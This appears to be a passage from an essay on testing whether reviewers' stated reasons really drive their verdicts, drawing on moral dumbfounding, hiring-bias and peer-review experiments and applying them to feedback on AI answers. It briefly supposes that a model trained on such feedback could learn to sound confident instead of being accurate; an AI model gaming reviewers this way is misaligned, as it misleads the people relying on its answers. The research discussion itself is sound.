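For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who, while travelling in France, decide to have sex once, out of curiosity. The researchers wrote it so that the usual objections to incest would not apply. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom, which addresses the concern about birth defects. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards, which addresses the concern about harm to their relationship. They keep it secret, so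 their family has nothing to be upset about.

At first, only 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. The interviewer asked the others why and challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned harm, the interviewer pointed out that nobody had been harmed, and if a student called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that this did not make it wrong. By the end, 32% said it was OK, an increase of about four people. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

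The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as holding on to a moral judgment with stubbornness and puzzlement but without supporting reasons. Not everyone seems to have been puzzled. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some students were flustered, while others were what the student who ran the experiment called "comfortably dumbfounded". Haidt proposed that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict and people look for reasons afterwards, which would make "birth defects" a rationalization.

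The story works like a text after a removal edit. If a student cites birth defects as the reason for condemning the siblings, but accepts that the story rules them out, the verdict can't depend on them. But the experiment had no unedited version in which Julie and Mark took no precautions, so the results don't show how much harsher the verdicts would have been with the harms left in.

### Students who did not believe the story

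Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that students accepted what the story said. They gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked them to rate how believable its assurances were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the assurances below 41.

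An interviewer might still have talked them out of these doubts, so Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. The students picked their reasons from a list of five possible harms and could add others. The interviewer then went over the precautions and told them it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur".

None of the 19 who heard this argument changed their verdict, but they did drop their reasons. The average number of listed harms that disapproving students cited fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Ten had also given a reason unrelated to harm, such as a rule against incest. After hearing that no harm was done, seven of those ten still said they had no strong reason, although the argument did not address their other reason.

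By the original standard, most of these students were dumbfounded. Yet the interviewer had barely changed their beliefs. When the researchers asked, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe the relationship would be unaffected. The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had withdrawn them because they felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

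Six of the seven students who did not disapprove believed that the relationship would be fine. But five of the seven also doubted that it would be free of bad consequences, so expecting some harm did not always lead students to condemn it.

Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who truly had no reason left. They surveyed 53 students about the story, and four weeks later asked whether they believed its assurances and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if no one gets hurt. Only 14 both accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and thought that harmless acts of this kind are acceptable. Four of the 14 had nevertheless said that it was not OK, and the researchers interviewed them:

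- One woman changed her verdict on the siblings.
- Another woman kept her verdict and gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable.
- One man said he had only been reporting what society thinks, and did not disapprove himself.
- The other man admitted that his answers conflicted and left them as they were.

Only the last man counted as dumbfounded, a rate of 1 in 53, or about 2%. That is a fair estimate of how many students in the whole group met the definition, but a much weaker guide to how often a verdict survives once the reason has really gone. That question concerns only the 14, and a 95% confidence interval for 1 in 14 runs from about 0.2% to 34%. The 14 were probably not typical either. Political views were related both to the verdict and to the beliefs the researchers used to select the 14, so they may have been inclined to approve anyway. The woman who changed her principle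 is also a doubtful case for the rationalist side, since she may have changed it to protect her verdict.

### Harm that could have happened

A reader can accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm and still think they took a terrible risk. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, and they might condemn the siblings for the same reason. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that the original story left this reason in place. The interviewer's reply that no harm was done does not address the risk.

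In their first experiment, 238 people read a version in which Julie and Mark were cousins, along with a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. People who thought it more likely that harm could have resulted also judged the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer. These correlations don't establish which judgment came first, since people who already think an act is wrong may go looking for dangers.

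A later experiment with 636 people dealt with that problem by changing what participants thought about. It resembles an addition edit with a placebo edit for comparison. After reading one of the stories, some people read three ways in which it could have led to harm, such as relatives finding out. Others read three harmless ways in which it could have gone differently, such as the cousins travelling in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average wrongness was:

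| Story | After neutral alternatives | After possible harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cousins | 4.57 | 5.04 | +0.47 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 | +0.35 |

Thinking about risk can make a judgment harsher, but the effects are small and the evidence in the cousins case is fairly weak (p = 0.04). People who read only the neutral alternatives still condemned both acts, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that condemnation already came from thoughts about risk.

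It doesn't rule out disgust either. Stanley and colleagues also had people rate how disgusted they felt, and in five of their six stories disgust correlated more strongly with the verdicts than risk did. In the story about the cousins, the correlation was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Royzman and colleagues had found that disgust no longer predicted verdicts once they took beliefs about the relationship into account, but they measured disgust through nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. A person can find something revolting without having any of these reactions. Stanley and colleagues don't deny that feelings matter, but they argue that dumbfounding research had not shown that feelings caused the verdicts, because it never varied people's feelings.

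### Having a reason and using it

In the thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, McHugh (2018) pointed out that the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study. McHugh and colleagues have repeated the task on a computer, which removes the pressure of facing an interviewer. Participants judge Julie and Mark, give their reasons and read counterarguments to the common ones. They then read a defence of the siblings and have to say whether the act was wrong. One possible answer is that it was wrong but they can't think of a reason.

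People still choose that answer, which shows that dumbfounding does not depend on an awkward interview. But the result does not answer Royzman and colleagues' main objection, since their own students chose a similar statement while expecting the siblings to suffer.

However, McHugh and colleagues have a good reply to the objection. Agreeing with a reason when a researcher suggests it does not show that the verdict rested on it. Someone who has just condemned the siblings will naturally agree that they might get hurt. So the researchers looked for stronger signs, such as whether people mentioned harm unprompted and objected to potential harm in other situations. Few people met every criterion, and when the researchers excluded only those who did, dumbfounding reappeared.

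That standard may be too strict. A person can be influenced by a danger without mentioning it, and can object to one risk while accepting another. Stanley and colleagues note that people condemn driving home drunk but not driving sober to the grocery store, although both endanger others. This does not show that danger is irrelevant to their view of drunk driving.

The two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof. Royzman and colleagues count someone as dumbfounded only if no reason remains that could support the verdict, while McHugh and colleagues want evidence that a remaining reason did support it. For a developer, the first standard is the right one for deciding whether an edit has removed the fault. If a reviewer still sees condescension in the edited answer, his reason has not yet been tested. The second standard is the right one for deciding whether the fault caused the rejection.

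### Asking whether the fault has gone

The polite version of the ibuprofen answer ends with "Hopefully that answers your question." The reviewer may still find "Hopefully" condescending, especially if he remembers the original, even if the person who checked the edit found nothing wrong. If he then rejects the new version, the developers might wrongly conclude that condescension was never the problem.

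A belief check guards against this by asking the reviewer whether he thinks the named feature has gone. The dumbfounding studies suggest some precautions:

- **Ask after the new verdict.** A question about condescension beforehand would tell him what to look for.
- **Don't announce the edit.** Royzman and colleagues' students stopped mentioning harm once the interviewer had declared that there was none. A reviewer who hears that the answer is now polite may likewise keep quiet about a tone that still bothers him.
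- **Have him mark the passage.** If he marks "Hopefully", the editor can remove that as well and ask for another verdict.
- **Ask other readers too.** They should mark condescending passages without accepting or rejecting the answer, so that no verdict colours their reading.

The last precaution matters because a verdict can lead someone to believe in a fault. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to infer harm where they see wrongdoing, so some of their students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already disapproved. Similarly, a reviewer who is annoyed by the late advice may find the whole answer condescending. If he accepts the answer once "Hopefully" is removed, the word mattered. If he finds a new condescending phrase after every edit, and other readers find none, he probably sees condescension because he has already rejected the answer.

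Dropping the reviewers who fail the check could make the edit look more effective than it is, because those who still find the polite version condescending may be stricter readers in general. It is safer to report the whole panel's verdicts first, then separately report the verdicts of those who thought the fault had gone.

### Switching which candidate is the man

A belief check doesn't help if the reviewer's reason changes to suit the verdict. Hiring experiments show how this can happen even when the reason accurately describes the candidate.

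Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, had people choose between a job candidate with more education and one with more experience. Some participants saw a better-educated man and a more experienced woman, and others saw the reverse. Participants tended to favour the man in both cases, and they gave education more weight when he was the better-educated candidate.

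Each of these decisions looks reasonable on its own. An employer who picks an educated man over an experienced woman and says that education matters most has cited a real difference and a sensible criterion. The problem appears only when the researchers swap the candidates' qualifications and education loses its importance.

Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, meaning clever reasoning for a questionable end. Their six studies covered gender and race in hiring and college admissions, and included participants who favoured their own group and others who favoured a different one. They argue that inflating the value of a preferred candidate's qualifications lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If that is right, the employer who praises education probably believes that education was the reason.

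Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found the same pattern with candidates for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whichever quality the male candidate had. They did not exaggerate how streetwise or educated he was.

Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before learning the candidates' gender. This counts against a defence an employer might offer, that education is more informative about men and so its importance should vary with gender. It suggests that the freedom to choose the criteria afterwards helped to produce the biased decisions, rather than only giving people a way to excuse them.

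The same method can test reviews of AI answers. Suppose developers suspect that reviewers simply prefer short answers, although nobody gives length as a reason. They write a short answer and a long one to the ibuprofen question. One answer lists the warning signs of stomach bleeding and the other gives the maximum dose. For half of the 200 reviewers, the short answer has the warning signs, and for the other half it has the dose. This is a crossed edit, because it varies the feature that reviewers name together with one that they don't. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

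| | Warning signs in the short answer | Warning signs in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the short answer | 70 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Chose the answer with the warning signs | 70 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Said that the warning signs mattered most | 62 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

Across both halves, reviewers chose the short answer 67.5% of the time and the answer with the warning signs 52.5% of the time. If neither feature mattered, both figures would be about 50%. So length mattered a good deal and the warning signs hardly at all, even though 62 reviewers in the first group said the warning signs mattered most. Developers who had tested only that group would have seen 70 reviewers choose the answer with the warning signs and might have added a criterion for warning signs.

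As in the stockings study, the figures describe only the group. To test a particular reviewer, the developers would have to show him both arrangements, preferably with different medical questions so that he doesn't notice the switch.

Some psychologists think that people who want to see themselves as fair discriminate mainly when a legitimate difference gives them cover. Such people might show no preference between a man and a woman with identical qualifications, but favour the man when the qualifications differ. Reviewers who feel that length is a shallow reason to reject an answer could behave the same way, so comparing two answers that differ only in length might not reveal a preference that a crossed edit would.

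To use a crossed edit, someone must first suspect the unnamed feature. Norton and colleagues had good grounds for suspecting gender, but with an AI answer there may be dozens of candidates, including length, formatting and the order of the advice. Uhlmann and Cohen's result suggests asking reviewers to rank their criteria before they see any answers, which doesn't require guessing the feature. If the ibuprofen reviewer had ranked tone last and then rejected the answer for its tone, that would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, since people can't always foresee what will bother them.

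### If the reviewer rejects the edited answer too

Suppose the reviewer rejects the polite version of the ibuprofen answer. Each possible explanation predicts a different result if the developers keep testing.

| Why he may still reject it | What to do next | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| He still finds it condescending | Have him mark the passages, then edit those | He accepts the answer once they are gone |
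| Another fault is enough by itself | Fix the other fault and try both tones | He rejects the condescending version and accepts the polite one |
| Condescension played no part | Fix the other fault and try both tones | He accepts both versions |
| He objects to something he can't put into words | Vary features he did not mention, across several answers | His verdicts follow one of those features |

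Trying both tones distinguishes overdetermination from rationalization only if the developers have found the other fault. If the reviewer still rejects both versions after the developers move the advice to the top, either the output has another fault or the developers have misjudged what he wants. They can't yet tell whether condescension mattered.

The last explanation and the third can both be true. A reviewer may respond to a feature he has never consciously considered. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found something like this in moral judgment. They tested three principles: that harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act, that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. All three affected people's judgments, but when people explained those judgments, they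 generally cited the principles about action and contact and not the one about intention.

Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often dumbfounded when justifying their judgment of an offensive but harmless act than of a harmful one. But they had much less trouble explaining their view of the person who did the offensive act, partly because such behaviour seems to reveal a lot about someone's character. Similarly, a reviewer who can't say what is wrong with a paragraph might be able to say what sort of doctor would write it. An answer such as "one who wants to get me out of the room" suggests where an editor could look for a feature to change, though it doesn't name one.

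The tester also has to be willing to accept the reason a person gives. In another part of their study, Björklund and colleagues invited students to drink juice after briefly dipping a sterilized cockroach in it. When students refused, the interviewer explained that the cockroach carried no risk of disease, and treated continued refusal as dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues object that students had a good reason to refuse, because drinking the juice would be unpleasant. Developers who have decided that only accuracy and tone count could make the same mistake by dismissing a reviewer's complaint that six paragraphs are tiring to read.

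If the edits reveal that a feature the reviewer didn't mention affects his verdicts, the developers still have to decide whether the objective should measure it. Showing the reviewer this pattern can help. An employer who learns that he has been favouring men will probably want to correct it. Someone who learns that he judges intended harm more harshly than harm caused as a side effect may say that he does believe this, but had never managed to put it into words.

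## Complaints of error that followed tone or results: AI answers and journal manuscripts

The hiring experiments changed a feature that nobody gave as a reason and looked at whom people chose. An editor can test a complaint the same way by leaving the criticized feature alone, changing something nobody mentioned, and asking people what is wrong with each version. If the complaint comes up more often for one version, something besides the criticized feature is helping to produce it.

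Complaints about errors suit this test well because someone else can check whether the error is there, which is much harder to do with complaints about condescension.

### Confident and hesitant chatbot answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people see fewer mistakes in an AI answer that sounds confident. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They also used instructions to write in simple or complex language, and generated some answers with no extra instruction. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model responding cautiously said it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. When told to be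 assertive, the same model began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers without seeing the hidden instructions. One group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, such as a factual mistake or needless repetition. Another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and the third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

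The instructions could have changed the content too. A model told to sound unsure may make fewer claims, and so fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues therefore marked the errors in 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number. They also left refusals out of the main comparison, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
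|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. The researchers found the opposite pattern, marking errors about half as often in the cautious answers.

The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be chance with so few answers. But the results would still suggest an effect of tone if both kinds had the same error rate, because the crowdworkers' marks should then have been about equal.

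A more serious worry is that the researchers expected assertiveness to hide errors and could tell how assertive each answer was when they labeled it. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. It would be better to rewrite each factual claim in neutral wording and have someone who has not seen the answers check the list.

Crowdworkers may have checked the assertive answers less carefully. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but were paid only £0.60 per pair of answers, and "I'm not sure" is a useful hint about where to look for errors. It is also reasonable to trust a confident speaker a little more, since people who know a subject often sound surer.

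That can't explain the figures for repetition, which a reader can see without trusting anyone. Crowdworkers marked it less often in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers marked it more often in the assertive ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a good impression of an answer makes all sorts of faults less noticeable.

Another result suggests that a bad impression has the opposite effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written to a different question. These irrelevant answers should be no less factually accurate than the model's other answers, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts separately from relevance. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and more contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then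 expect to find mistakes in it.

Not every change of style had this effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones.

### Changing a few words

Hosking and colleagues' models wrote each answer afresh, so the cautious and assertive versions were different texts. Later experiments keep more of the text fixed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which studies how people read AI explanations, swaps individual words, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in the hedged version of an explanation and words such as "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident version. The tone is random, whether or not the explanation contains an error, and checks guard against changes in length.

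*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) applies a similar method to AI fact-checking. It starts with a neutral answer and adds either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or confident phrases such as "Undoubtedly". Each claim has six answers, one for each combination of two levels of detail and three levels of confidence.

Even these small changes can alter what an answer claims. The woman who has taken ibuprofen for three weeks can accurately be told that it "may damage your kidneys" but not that it "will definitely damage your kidneys", so a reader who marks only the second as an error is reading carefully. Similarly, adding "I cannot provide a definitive answer" partly withdraws an answer's conclusion, which gives people good reason to believe it less.

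A hedge can also be useful information. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges in which a Helper gave instructions for placing puzzle pieces and a Worker replied. They rated the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that the Worker had acted correctly. The table shows their average ratings for four kinds of reply, and how much higher they rated correct actions than wrong ones.

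| Worker's reply | Perceived correctness | Apparent confidence | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

People doubted the hedged replies more than the generic ones. Their doubt was justified, since the Worker had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly on these puzzles. Readers of the generic replies could not tell its successes from its failures. The described replies sounded no less confident than the generic ones but also lowered people's ratings, presumably because they gave people something to check. The self-hedged replies, which the study treats as exploratory, sounded as unsure as the hedged ones but helped people much less.

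A complaint that follows tone is not necessarily biased. In the puzzle study, people had good reason to doubt the hedged replies. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers drew more complaints even though, as far as the researchers could tell, they contained no more errors. The two cases would look alike without the researchers' labels.

Length is even harder to change alone. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so people who chose it may have been responding to its quality or its length. The researchers generated long versions to be judged against the best outputs, and 12 of the original annotators returned to make 300 new judgments. But a model can't make an answer longer without adding useful facts, padding or mistakes. *JudgmentBench* warns that its calculation does not separate a bias towards length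 from a response to substance.

Using AI judges would not avoid these problems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature and found that language models favoured vague and flattering answers more than human annotators did.

### Searching for features that nobody named

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the feature to vary. Developers with many rejected answers may not know which feature to vary. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for candidate features in existing data where people have chosen between two answers to the same prompt.

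Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then learns to describe these differences with 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and gives it a description, such as "uses emojis". The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

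log-odds that answer A wins = α + β × (feature difference) + γ × (length difference)

Here β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when the difference in length is held constant. If length were left out, a feature that is merely common in long answers would look important, because longer answers often win.

The results for confidence vary with the setting. In HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot comparisons, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question was associated with a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was associated with a win rate 8 points higher. But in PRISM, where many of the conversations concern values, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral was associated with a win rate 8 points lower. A developer should therefore test confidence on the kind of question the rejected answer addresses.

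These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues note that the features may not cause people's choices. For example, an answer that expresses uncertainty may also be less useful. An editor can use the method to choose which feature to try changing, but still has to make the edit to find out whether that feature matters.

Movva and colleagues also compared their features with annotators' written explanations for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two answers. The match rate was 33.3% with four features that did not apply to the pair. This is encouraging evidence that annotators often name real differences, but much weaker evidence that those differences decided their choices, since the employers who praised a man's education were also describing something real.

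### Journal referees and unwelcome results

A journal referee is an expert who advises an editor on whether to publish a manuscript, and usually has to give reasons. Results should have little effect on a complaint about the methods, since researchers normally settle the methods before they know the results. An experimenter can therefore send referees the same methods with different results.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did this with 75 referees from a behaviourist psychology journal, 67 of whom returned reviews. The invented manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested once the rewards stop. Behaviourists mostly denied that it does. Some referees read results that supported the behaviourist view, and others read results that contradicted it. To make this small change, Mahoney swapped the data and labels of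 two of the three groups of children, so the graph showed the same three curves with two names exchanged. Another group of referees received no results and judged the introduction and methods.

| | Results supported behaviourism | Results contradicted it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic (0 to 6) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Quality of the methods (0 to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Recommendation (0 to 6) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
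| Noticed an error in the methods | 25% | 71% | 36% |

Referees rated the same methods much lower when the results were unwelcome. One referee who read the unwelcome version wrote, "There are so many problems with this paper", while another who read the welcome version found "little to criticize".

The last row of the table concerns a mistake in the manuscript that Mahoney had not noticed. The manuscript said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees with welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome results. The referees without results had less chance to catch the mistake, because they did not see a table that gave the number of children as 12.

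With groups this small, a couple of referees could have changed the result. Two other groups reviewed papers with ambiguous results and recommended rejection more firmly than anyone else. Yet only 11 of these 27 referees noticed the error, so disliking a paper did not reliably lead referees to find it. Referees' agreement with one another about the methods was only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.69.

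Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger trial, with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. They made up a report of a medical trial and planted errors in it deliberately. One version reported that the main result was positive and the other that there was no difference. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary for science editors, lists three forms of bias that the trial found:

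- **Recommendation:** 97.3% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version.
- **Errors:** They found an average of 0.41 of the planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.
- **Methods:** They gave the methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, although the two sections were identical.

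The difference in methods scores is much smaller than the one Mahoney found, but with 210 reviewers it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Reviewers who read a manuscript with positive results found fewer than half as many errors as the other reviewers.

AI reviewers could have the opposite problem. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted faulty reasoning in 133 papers, for example by making a conclusion stronger than the results supported. For comparison, they also made harmless edits to spelling, grammar and layout. They tested 12 automatic reviewers, all built on models from 2025 or earlier, and the faulty reasoning did not change any reviewer's reviews significantly more than the harmless edits did.

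### Whether results should affect a view of the methods

Reviewers in Emerson and colleagues' trial could fairly defend giving lower scores to the version that found no difference. A small study can show that a drug has a large effect but can't rule out a modest one, so the same methods may be good enough for one conclusion and too weak for another. This is a poor explanation for the difference in how many planted errors the reviewers reported, because both versions contained the same errors.

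Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *The Null Result Penalty*, tested a complaint that this defence does not cover. They asked economists about studies that did or did not find an effect, keeping the sample size and the precision of the estimates the same. The economists still thought the studies without an effect had less precise estimates. They also rated those studies' quality 37.3% of a standard deviation lower, according to VoxEU's article on the experiment, *null result penalty*. PhD students and journal editors showed a similar bias, so experience doesn't seem to remove it.

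Another defence is that a surprising result may indicate an error. A behaviourist with good evidence that rewards are harmless might sensibly recheck a study that contradicts it. This justifies reading the unwelcome paper more carefully, but the same mistake still gets through in a welcome paper.

The bias may be weaker in real decisions than in these experiments. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts that researchers had actually submitted. After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with both no preference and odds nearly twice as high. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a later experiment with conference reviewers, which found a preference for significant results but "not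 a huge effect". Discover also reports that those reviewers may have been unusually aware of the problem.

### A correct complaint with another cause

The referees who pointed out that eight children can't be divided into groups of three were right, and presumably sincere. But most of the referees with welcome results did not make the complaint, although their manuscripts contained the same sentence. The error was probably necessary for the complaint, since few people would object to a correct number, but it was not sufficient. Whether referees complained seems to have depended on the results as well.

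This could have happened in two ways. A referee may have decided to reject the paper because of its results and then looked for a respectable objection. In that case "the methods are weak" is a rationalization, even though it is true. Or the results may have made him suspicious, so he read more closely, found the error and rejected the paper because of it. Then his stated reason did cause the rejection, though he might have missed the same error in a paper he liked.

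Mahoney's results can't separate these explanations, because every version contained the error. Referees' ratings of the methods correlated at 0.94 with their recommendations in the two groups with clear results, but the correlation would be high under either explanation. A crossed edit, in which referees review both the welcome and the unwelcome paper with and without the error, would help. If correcting the number of children made referees more willing to accept the unwelcome paper, the error was part of the reason for rejecting it. If it made no difference, the complaint was probably a rationalization, unless the paper had other faults that were enough for rejection.

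Developers should respond differently depending on which explanation is right. Suppose reviewers keep rejecting hesitant medical answers as inaccurate. If hesitation makes reviewers check more carefully and the errors they find are real, developers should correct those errors and look for the ones reviewers miss in confident answers. If reviewers simply dislike hesitation, making the answers more accurate may not stop the complaints. A system trained to avoid them might learn to sound surer instead of being right more often.

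Hosking and colleagues found some preliminary evidence of this. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and answers from Llama 2, which its developers had trained with human feedback, were more assertive than other models' answers with similar scores. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause.

In the ibuprofen case, the complaint did not mention that the advice came late, so that is the feature to change. An editor moves the advice to the first paragraph and leaves the two condescending lines exactly as they are. Half of a fresh panel reads the original, half reads the new version, and everyone says what, if anything, is wrong with the answer. If fewer people call the new version condescending, the late advice contributed to that complaint.

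Mentioning condescension beforehand would tell the panel what to look for, as with the belief check. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had just checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than other people's scores were.

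## Supplying the fact that a rejected option was said to lack

Reviewers often reject an answer because it leaves something out, such as the maximum dose of a drug. An editor can test that reason by adding the missing fact and asking for a new verdict. Rastogi did this with language models as the reviewers. A model given a fresh prompt has no memory of its earlier verdict, so an experimenter can show it five versions of the same case without one verdict influencing the next.

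The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its six main models are small open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so its figures may not apply to larger models, let alone to people. But the design would also work with human reviewers.

### One film and five prompts

Each model read a question and short profiles of four or six candidate answers, and picked one. It then had to say which candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot, models gave such a reason in 72.5% of cases when asked and in 20.8% when not asked. Most of the reasons were therefore given because the models were asked for them, as is also the case when a reviewer has to fill in a comment box.

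One question was which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. It rejected a 1921 film, *The Hole in the Wall*, "because the profile does not mention the director's death". Rastogi took a sentence from another candidate's profile, changed its subject, and added it to the 1921 film's profile, which then stated that the film "was Rollin's final film, as the director died in 2010". The added sentence is false, but it supplies the only detail the model had cited as missing.

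The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Any new sentence might have had that effect, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant one of similar length: the film "was the 39th season of the Segunda División de Chile", a football league. Rastogi then tried each sentence in the profile of *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned. A fifth prompt contained no edits.

| Sentence added | Profile it went into | Model's choice |
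|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* (named rival) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Football league | *The Hole in the Wall* (named rival) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* (unmentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Football league | *The Subterraneans* (unmentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Rastogi compared the two sentences in the same profile to isolate the effect of content, and the same sentence in two profiles to isolate the effect of location. As a check, he also ran the unedited prompt, and the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 items.

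The option that the model didn't mention also lacked a date of death. If the model penalizes any candidate without one, adding one should help that option too. In this example, it helped only the film that the model had said lacked one.

### Complaints about gaps that were not there

This test works only when the fact is really missing, so it can't be used on the specific complaints that were false, about 32% of them. The rate was almost the same for complaints that models volunteered (31.6%) and those they gave on request (31.8%), so asking for complaints doesn't seem to have caused the mistakes.

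Human reviewers make the same mistake. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Of the weaknesses the reviewers listed, 15.2% rested on a false claim about the paper, and the paper already answered 26.4% of their questions.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure for mostly human-written reviews of language-processing papers. Among 6,466 comments, experts had found 308 factual errors, of which 145 were false claims that the paper lacked something. That is 2.2% of all comments, but it isn't comparable with the 32% because many of the comments don't claim that anything is missing. One reviewer objected that the researchers had tested their technique only on Gopher, a model that didn't seem to be publicly available, but the paper's appendix reported results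 with a public model.

A reviewer's complaint can be false and still be the real reason for the rejection. Suppose the ibuprofen answer gives the maximum dose in its fourth paragraph, and a reviewer overlooks it and rejects the answer for leaving it out. The editor could move the existing sentence to the top instead of repeating the dose. If the reviewer then accepts the answer, the developers learn that the dose appeared too far down, which calls for a different correction from a missing dose.

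Software can help find such complaints, but not reliably. Song and colleagues' program splits a comment into separate claims and checks each against the paper. Given one false comment and one correct one, its main version rates the false one as more suspicious 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. If an answer is only six paragraphs long, a person can read it to check the complaint.

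### What the named fact changed

Rastogi ran the experiment in three parts. Part A used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with four candidates per question, Part B used three other models, and Part C used the Part A models with six candidates.

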